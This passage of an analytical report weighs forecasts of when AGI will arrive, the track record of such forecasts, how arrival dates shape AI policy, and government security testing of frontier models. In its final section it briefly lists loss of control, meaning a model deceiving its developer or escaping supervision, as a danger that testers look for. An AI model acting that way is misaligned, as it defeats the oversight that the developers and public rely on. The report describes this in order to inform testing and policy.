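*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post, makes a more dramatic case with a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. To scale up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year, and the post expects only a modest improvement in return. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, which allows a comparison with the panel's forecast:

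- electricity needed: 5 × 31,000 = 155,000 TWh
- use by 92 gigawatts of data centres in a year: 92 × 8,760 hours = about 806 TWh
- time needed: 155,000 ÷ 806 = about 190 years

If chips and algorithms together became a thousand times more efficient, the same training would take ten weeks. So the calculation rules out repeating the progress of the last few years with more hardware alone, but the forecasts for 2027 assume that algorithms will improve quickly.

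If compute grows quickly until about 2030 and then hits a limit that slows its growth, AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any given year after it. Someone who accepts this argument should see a fair chance of AGI this decade and expect a long wait if it doesn't arrive by then. Patel's own forecast roughly follows this pattern.

AI companies could run out of money before they run out of power. In December 2026, Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, compared them to airlines because of their thin margins and growing competition. Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports him saying that about 90% of the companies that invest in AI have seen no return. Some of the panel's forecasters also wrote that high valuations and the rush to build data centres looked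 like a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

Todd's figures show frontier companies' combined revenue growing eightfold a year in early 2026, which is evidence against a bubble. But customers can keep paying for a while without seeing a return. If investors lost patience, companies would build fewer data centres, though they would keep the chips and models they already had.

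Suitable training data is scarcest for work that a program cannot check. A model can practise mathematics and programming almost endlessly because programs can check its answers. Much of what doctors and lawyers know is tacit, as Narayanan points out, and someone has to make it available to the models. Companies can pay for this work one occupation at a time, but the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

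### Diminishing returns to automated research

Forecasts of AGI soon after 2027 mostly depend on AI researchers improving AI faster than the remaining problems get harder. In the 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, even some people who took this possibility seriously had doubts about it.

METR asked participants to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 rose only from 20% to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. Both groups thought post-training improvements were the part of AI progress most likely to speed up, and doubted that companies could add physical compute much faster. The survey's experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human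 researchers, but some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

The survey was small, and the 2029 deadline left little time for an acceleration to show up, so participants who gave low numbers did not necessarily expect research to stall. Their written reasons are more informative. One participant compared training on a benchmark to teaching to the test, where "you can achieve results without achieving broad transfer of skills". Another thought that novelty and open-ended planning mattered greatly in AI research and that the benchmark in question captured neither well.

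Narayanan thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. One is a model that suggests thousands of small changes, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are the settings of a training run). Another is AI that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure both, but he sees no reason it should make them creative.

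Efficiency may be enough, however. In the AI Futures Model, more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. More compute has so far made models better at a wide range of work, including work that is hard to grade. For Narayanan to be right, the link between compute and performance across this range would have to weaken.

Patel expects diminishing returns even from AI that learns on the job. According to a passage quoted by a reader of Patel, the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their clients, but another thousand would learn less, and the millionth might encounter almost nothing new. This is a good reason to doubt that such learning alone would cause an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to expect AGI late, because a consultant that had learned everything a million others knew would already be very good at the job.

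Narayanan argues that some tasks have hard limits. Chaos theory makes it practically impossible to predict the exact weather a year ahead, and he suspects that many other tasks are already near such a limit. This is an argument against superintelligence but not against AGI, which only has to match people, who face the same limits.

### Who changed their mind in 2026

In 2025 many experts became more doubtful about early AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that in early 2026 many suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

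In the December speech, Marcus said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems still lacked reliability and deep understanding. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Nobody can game a proof of an open problem in this way, so their argument doesn't cover the September results. But Marcus's prediction about 2027 is cautious, and most of the panel's experts would probably agree with it.

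In July, Narayanan considered recursive self-improvement achievable in the laboratory and took the companies pursuing it seriously, but he still expected economic change to take decades. The mathematics results came two months later and don't contradict that expectation. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 was winning people over to their view, since one product should not change anyone's picture of AI's overall trajectory. By the same logic, one impressive product should not refute their view.

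According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work suggests that AI has not clearly reached that point. However, a personal assistant's tasks are less demanding than that work, and the test is vague enough that people could disagree about whether AI has passed it.

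Patel and Karpathy made their arguments in 2025, before this year's results. The panel gave its AGI dates in the spring, before September. In 2025 its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened in less than a year. Experts whose late dates for AGI come from the same general expectation of slow progress should now bring them forward, though those who were thinking of untidy office work have much less reason to.

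## Developers' predictions and the record of past forecasts

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly predict human-level AI within a few years, far earlier than the expert panel's median forecast. They can see unreleased models, but they also profit when investors and customers believe them. Enough forecasts by company leaders and others have now reached their target dates to compare their accuracy.

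### What company leaders have predicted

| Who | When | What they predicted | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" | The end of President Trump's term, in January 2029 |
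| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | "Late 2026 or early 2027" |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An AI research "intern", then an automated AI researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Powerful AI is "likely" if current trends hold for another year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Gizmodo reported the predictions by Musk and Altman and the one Amodei made in January 2025. Musk's date has passed, and his prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, because at the end of 2025 the best model still failed about half of the programming tasks that take a person five hours.

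Anthropic published two versions of its forecast in March 2025. In the announcement of its advice to the White House, it wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". The advice itself was more tentative and gave a longer period, saying that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By June 2026 the forecast was also conditional. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve steadily with more compute, hold for "only a year or two longer". The predicted wait was therefore still up to two years, about the same as in the announcement fifteen months earlier.

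OpenAI's dates are targets, and a company can influence whether it meets a target by how hard it works and how it defines success. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that Altman announced the dates on a livestream, where he spoke of a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information attributed the date of March 2028 to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its intern, which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The automated researcher, by contrast, would have to set its own research questions.

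According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's AI research intern is supposed to handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents working unaided completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These claims are compatible because a person directs the intern and the definition sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for each day of human work, but eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

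### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the US public when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who answered and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

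More than half of the staff expected that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how better AI would affect employment.

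A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), gives more detail on the method. The public sample was 10,980 people from an online panel that anyone can join. Between 12% and 21% of them, depending on the question, answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

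The staff sample was 1,334 people, perhaps a quarter of the company's workforce, which Nolan (2026) puts at more than 5,000 in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Sacher and colleagues stress that the staff's answers are not the company's official forecast.

When the polling company repeated the public survey in late September, the 39% had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question. This may be because OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem between the two surveys.

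Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The answers implied US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median member of the public and 17.1% for the median employee. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual rate. Either the public expects much more from AI than people assume, or the model predicts rapid growth even from fairly modest expectations.

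### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Anthropic's staff have more experience with AI at work than almost anyone else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours at the company for every hour an employee worked. In the expectations survey, 59% of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said the same.

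This is good evidence about programming and AI research, but much weaker evidence about accounting, which few people at Anthropic do and which most companies have not reorganised around AI. Staff can also see the next model some months before the public does, but nobody has seen the models of 2029. Insiders sometimes have little evidence. When Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, most of its tests had become too easy to be informative, and METR found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

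The commercial interest is very large. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion later in the month. Its value depends heavily on how much work investors expect AI to do. Insiders' early dates also have an innocent explanation, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it.

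Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its defenders can cite this as evidence that raising the share price is not its only aim. But warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous also promotes the capabilities of the company's product.

Anthropic has sped up its AI development even though Amodei has called for slower progress, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

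Company leaders' past forecasts give some idea of how wrong they are likely to be, which can't be judged from their motives. In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts and found that company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

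It isn't obvious how to apply this to longer forecasts. If leaders' predictions are up to a year too early, Anthropic's "early 2027" becomes early 2028 at the latest. If developments take up to three times as long as leaders predict, the two years from March 2025 become as many as six, which moves the date to early 2031 at the latest. Too few of the leaders' long-range predictions have reached their target dates to show which correction is better.

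### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of forecasts made before ChatGPT. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks spent four months in 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

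| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should still happen about once in 43 times, so one such miss proves little. Four misses look worse, but how much worse depends on how closely the questions were related. These were closely related, because a better language model usually does better on all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four results would be the product of the four probabilities, which is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. The evidence would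 then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, if the four results amount to a single surprise, its probability is up to 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the evidence favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, but this made them less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field, which happened to be right for AI.

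Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which gave the rule an advantage, but the result is still some evidence for extrapolation.

The same superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for what the organisers called "advanced AI", and the AI experts gave 2046. The requirements now seem modest. The system had to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with a sceptical judge, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn one old video game from at most 100 hours of play. In 2026, the superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave 2047 for AGI, a much harder threshold.

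### Forecasts made since late 2024

More recently, 421 volunteers answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI, around the start of 2025. Epoch AI scored their answers a year later. The rows about 2026 come from Todd.

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) score, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 88% | 80.9% |
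| Cybench (cybersecurity) score, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, who was above most of the panel | 32% | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel | 3 hours | Passed in April |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
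| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The volunteers predicted benchmark scores well, partly because some of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The panel also had that information but made less accurate predictions. In August 2025, Todd forecast a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the volunteers had forecast for the end of 2025, and most of the panel forecast even lower scores.

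Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread the scale of test scores. On a test like FrontierMath, going from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, so a small rise in a low score can be a sign of a big one to come.

Hardly anyone foresaw the results in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted one, but Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

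Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that this is what happened. This was an easy forecast to get right, though, because a small effect so far is consistent with AGI arriving in either 2028 or 2060. The volunteers overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

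Todd has a stake in the comparison. He writes a newsletter about AGI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and was scoring his own forecasts against other people's. He concludes that his were better than most, but he chose which ones to discuss. He does report his failures plainly, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high. The tournament supports his claim that forecasters underestimated AI. The volunteers' results support it less well, since the volunteers were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified.

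### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that events had moved at 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

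The errors went in both directions. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. AI was speeding up research, but well behind the scenario's schedule, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Public attention to AI had also grown much less than expected. China's government merges the country's leading AI projects in mid-2026 in the scenario, but it had not done so.

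If the whole scenario is stretched evenly, it is simple to convert the pace into a date. AI passes the human level about 27 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025:

- at 90% of the speed: 27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 months, so October 2027
- at 70% of the speed: 27 ÷ 0.7 = 39 months, so mid-2028

But there is little reason to expect the scenario's timeline to stretch evenly. The part that the group could grade describes AI agents gradually improving and companies earning more from them, which many people expected. The scenario's boldest claim is that automated research then makes progress much faster, mostly in 2027. A forecaster could be right about the gradual improvement and wrong about the acceleration. METR's November finding on the speed of research at Anthropic is the first substantial evidence about the acceleration, and by that measure events were ahead of the scenario.

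### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

AI improved faster than most forecasters expected between 2022 and 2026, but the dozens of results that show this are not independent evidence. FrontierMath scores, time horizons and programming scores rose together, helped by the same advances in training, so a forecaster who underestimated one probably underestimated the others.

Progress on the questions that forecasters are asked is also likely to be faster than progress on the rest of what AGI requires. Organisers need outcomes that someone can score within a year or two, and benchmarks are ideal for this. Testing whether an AI could run an office for six months is much more expensive. Developers work to raise their scores on well-known tests, and according to Epoch AI, improving the score on SWE-Bench Verified is part of some people's jobs.

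People can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI much later than Lifland does, and an important reason is that he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing real jobs. High scores in 2026 don't settle that disagreement. Among the volunteers, those who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the 2025 results slightly more accurately than those who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

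Revenue is closer than any benchmark to a measure of useful work, and it is what the volunteers most clearly underestimated, even though half of them expected HLMI by 2030. This is the best evidence in the record against the view that AI is improving on tests without becoming much more useful. But revenue doesn't show how many kinds of job AI can do, since a company can earn a great deal by selling to programmers alone.

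Adopting the date given by the group with the best record doesn't help much either. In the tournament, the experts did better on AI than the superforecasters. On the 2026 panel, the experts gave the later date for AGI, 2050 against 2047, so trusting the more accurate group would move the forecast three years later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, in the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on human extinction and other long-term risks.

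More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five of those experts answered.

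## How arrival dates are used to argue for policies

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 relevant responses, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them. Anthropic's response, sent on 6 March, is the clearest example of a company deriving policies from an arrival date. The company tentatively forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027, but wrote twice, much more firmly, that it would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

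Anthropic made six requests:

- Testing: the government should be able to check any powerful model, foreign or American, for security risks. Anthropic expected dramatic advances within two to four years, including in areas relevant to biological weapons and hacking.
- Export controls: stricter limits on chip sales, so that China gets powerful AI later.
- Laboratory security: better protection against theft, because one stolen model would give a rival much of what the chip controls are meant to deny it.
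- Energy: 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.
- Government adoption: AI tools wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video.
- Economic preparation: better statistics on how people use AI at work, and a study of what AI might do to the tax base.

The energy request depends most directly on the date. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts. Several developers training at that scale would together need tens of gigawatts, plus more to run the finished models. Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target is very ambitious. The expert panel's median forecast is that hyperscale data centres worldwide will grow by 56 gigawatts between 2024 and the end of 2030, and Anthropic wanted nearly that much in one country in less than three years.

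The time it takes to build power lines could alone make that impossible. In its own response, OpenAI (2025) noted that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. Most of the new power would therefore have to come from plants close to the data centres or connected to existing lines. Anthropic's suggestions included building power plants and data centres together on federal land.

### The same requests without a date

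OpenAI wrote that American AI was approaching AGI but did not predict when it would arrive. It instead stressed that China's Communist Party was determined to lead in AI by 2030. It asked for purely voluntary testing, preemption of state laws on frontier models, and continued freedom to train on copyrighted material. Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also asked for preemption and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to the harm misguided regulation can do.

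Policy institutes disagreed with the companies and with one another. According to a comparison by Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the Center for Data Innovation objected that export controls hurt American firms without meaningfully slowing China. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that agencies rushing to adopt AI could waste money on "snake oil". Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, wanted the government to promote open innovation and base its AI policy on evidence.

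The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The law firm Katten (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions in it, and McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) describes the plan's goals as nonbinding.

| Anthropic's request | OpenAI and Google | The Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI: voluntary. Google: standards developed with industry | Continued government evaluation of frontier models |
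| Export controls | OpenAI: strict for China, looser for more countries. Google: lighter burdens on US cloud companies | Support for keeping advanced chips from adversaries |
| Laboratory security | Both: more sharing of intelligence about threats | More coordination on security |
| Energy | Both: faster permits and more transmission | Faster permits |
| Government adoption | Both: quicker approval and purchasing | Fewer obstacles to purchasing |
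| Economic preparation | Both: training for workers | Retraining, and monitoring of AI's effect on jobs |

Anthropic welcomed the plan and said that many of its recommendations reflected the March submission. The company's main complaints were that the plan did too little to make developers disclose their safety testing, and that the administration had recently reversed course and decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

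The White House's reasons for adopting these ideas do not depend on Anthropic's forecast. According to the plan, which researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS annotate in *Noteworthy* (2025), the United States is in a race for dominance, large organisations are adopting AI too slowly, and AI will complement people's work rather than replace it. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept all three claims and still want faster permits.

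People who expect advanced AI soon can still disagree about which policies to support. Anthropic and OpenAI both thought very advanced AI was close, but Anthropic was prepared to accept compulsory testing, while OpenAI wanted protection from state safety laws. They disagreed about how to handle the risks and how much of a disadvantage regulation would be in the race with China.

### From disclosure to binding rules

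In June 2026 Amodei set out a much larger programme in an essay covering AI regulation, jobs and taxes, faster approval of drugs that AI helps to develop, limits on governments' use of AI against their own citizens, and a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The part on regulation changed most from 2025.

Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, so that legislators could later use the information to write narrower, binding rules. It helped pass such laws in California,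 New York and Illinois.

He now thinks it is time for binding rules, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview showed about AI's hacking abilities. He wants the government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

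Anthropic's forecast had barely changed in those fifteen months, so its new position must come from the evidence about risk. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic had already said that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Anthropic can fairly say that it followed its own rule, although it also set the condition, built the model that met it and decided that the condition had been met.

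The forecast mainly affects how fast Amodei wants governments to act. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he worries that recent government action is at least a year behind AI's progress. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

### The lead-time calculation

Suppose a measure takes L years to enact and build. If AI arrives sooner, the measure comes too late, so the chance of being late is the forecast probability of arrival within L years. The usual argument is that acting now pays if

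probability of arrival within L years × avoidable loss > cost of acting early

The avoidable loss is the harm that the measure would prevent if it were ready in time. This loss has to be at least the cost divided by the probability.

If Congress starts work in December 2026 on a law that takes three years, the law will be ready at the end of 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. Spread evenly over the 13 years from the end of 2026, that is about 1.5% a year, or roughly 5% by the end of 2029. The true figure is probably lower, since most such curves start close to zero. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, so its chance by the end of 2029 must be at least as high.

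| Forecast | Chance of arrival by the end of 2029 | Avoidable loss must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, AGI | About 5% | 20 |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | At least 35–65% | At most 1.5–3 |

The law can be worthwhile even if the panel's dates are right, as long as the harm it prevents is large enough. Redwood Research put only about a 6% chance on powerful AI by early 2027, yet described society as "massively underpreparing" for the risks. These views are compatible because, at a 6% chance, a precaution is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent is more than 17 times its cost.

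However, the rule is flawed because it measures the value of already having the law, which a government that starts today will not have for three years. If AI arrives in 2028, the law will be late whether Congress starts now or next December. Waiting a year would make an otherwise timely law late only if AI arrives in 2030.

The two forecasts differ about twelvefold on the chance that AI arrives by the end of 2029, but perhaps only threefold on the chance that a year's delay in starting matters. The panel puts the chance of arrival in a single year at about 1.5%. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder, a lower threshold, a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That averages 4 percentage points a year, though the chance for 2030 is probably higher.

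A very early forecast is a better argument for measures that take months than for a law that takes three years to come into effect. If work on such a law had begun when Amodei published his essay, it would take effect in mid-2029, one to two years after the dates he gives for powerful AI. This may be why he hopes for policies "adopted much faster than usual".

A late law can still be useful, since a testing requirement that begins in 2029 would cover every model released after that. AGI may also be the wrong event to plan around, because a law on cyberattacks needs to be ready when AI can carry out serious attacks, and Amodei argues that it already can. Someone who accepts the panel's date of 2050 for AGI can still think such a law is overdue.

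A forecast can also change faster than a legislature can act. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues put Lifland's median for the automated coder at mid-2030. By November, Lifland and his co-authors all expected the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. A government that had planned around the April date would have had to reconsider after seven months.

### Which measures need an early date

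Some of the requests are worth granting no matter when AGI arrives. OpenAI reports that federal security approval for a cloud service takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent, and sees no clear evidence that the longer process protects data better. If that is right, a shorter process would be useful even if AI stopped improving. Asking about AI in the Census Bureau's surveys costs little, and data for missed years can't be collected later.

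Some policies are worthwhile only if AI arrives early. The United States will need more electricity under almost any forecast, but building 50 gigawatts by 2027 means paying extra for speed, and that money is wasted if the demand comes ten years later. OpenAI suggested using the Defense Production Act to put data centres' orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders, which would save AI companies time but delay the other customers.

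A government can also avoid choosing a date by tying a measure to something it can observe. Amodei would provide long-term income support only if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, and impose stricter regulation only if AI threatens humanity as a whole. But such a trigger only works if someone can detect it and the government can respond before the harm occurs. Congress would gain very little if it waited for the trigger before starting on a law that takes three years to write. It would have to pass a law beforehand that specifies the trigger and the response, and keep funding the tests that detect the trigger. Those tests can stop being useful, as most of Anthropic's tests for automated research did.

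### Misfires and interested parties

Amodei himself raises the main objection to acting early, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He has seen this in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that if a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Laws are much harder to change than a company's policy, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

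The lead-time calculation can include the risk that a rule written today addresses the wrong danger. If the rule has only a one-in-four chance of addressing the right one, the avoidable loss has to be four times larger to justify it. The factor rises from 20 to 80 on the panel's dates, and from 1.5–3 to about 6–11 on the AI Futures Project's. Waiting improves the odds of writing a good rule but leaves less time to act. Disclosure laws and government testing teams are attractive because they improve those odds while legislators wait, and they cost little if AGI turns out to be far off.

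The people who make the forecasts may also be advocates. The AI Futures Project delayed its August forecast partly because it was finishing two pieces on how governments should regulate AI. Its forecasters admit that a subconscious bias towards their existing views may have influenced some of their estimates, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Anthropic is spending substantial money to support its proposals. Advocacy doesn't make the forecasts wrong, since anyone who sincerely expected AGI in 2027 would probably campaign about it. But governments don't need to trust the campaigners to justify a policy that makes sense even at the panel's 5% estimate.

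Companies may also profit from the rules they propose. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. Amodei's compute threshold would exempt small models, but not a new competitor building a large one. OpenAI would also benefit from its proposals, because voluntary testing and preemption would spare it the cost of complying with state laws.

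Anthropic's requests for cheap, plentiful power and more government purchasing deserve more suspicion than its request for compulsory testing. Testing would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which could cost the company a great deal, and institutes that don't sell AI also wanted to keep the government's testing body. The other two requests carry no comparable risk for Anthropic, although it has since promised to cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centres.

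## Security testing of advanced models

Governments test advanced AI models to find out, ideally before release, whether they could help cause a disaster. The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals both cover the four dangers that Amodei lists, and testers have a different question about each:

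- Biological weapons: does the model give help that a person could not find in public sources?
- Cyberattacks: can it find and exploit weaknesses in software?
- Loss of control: does it deceive its developer or escape supervision?
- Automated research: does it speed up research enough to make the other three dangers worse?

American state laws cover the first three in some form, but not automated research. None of the four has an agreed test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers loss of control and automated research the furthest from having one. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to evaluate automated research, but it covered only that company.

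A bad test result has an effect only if a rule attaches a consequence to it. No US federal law does so yet, and developers there decide for themselves whether to release a model. The European Union can restrict a model's access to the EU market.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to agree to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed similar agreements, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. American companies also work with the British institute.

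The White House became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House then postponed signing the executive order, planned for 21 May, over concerns about American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

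President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
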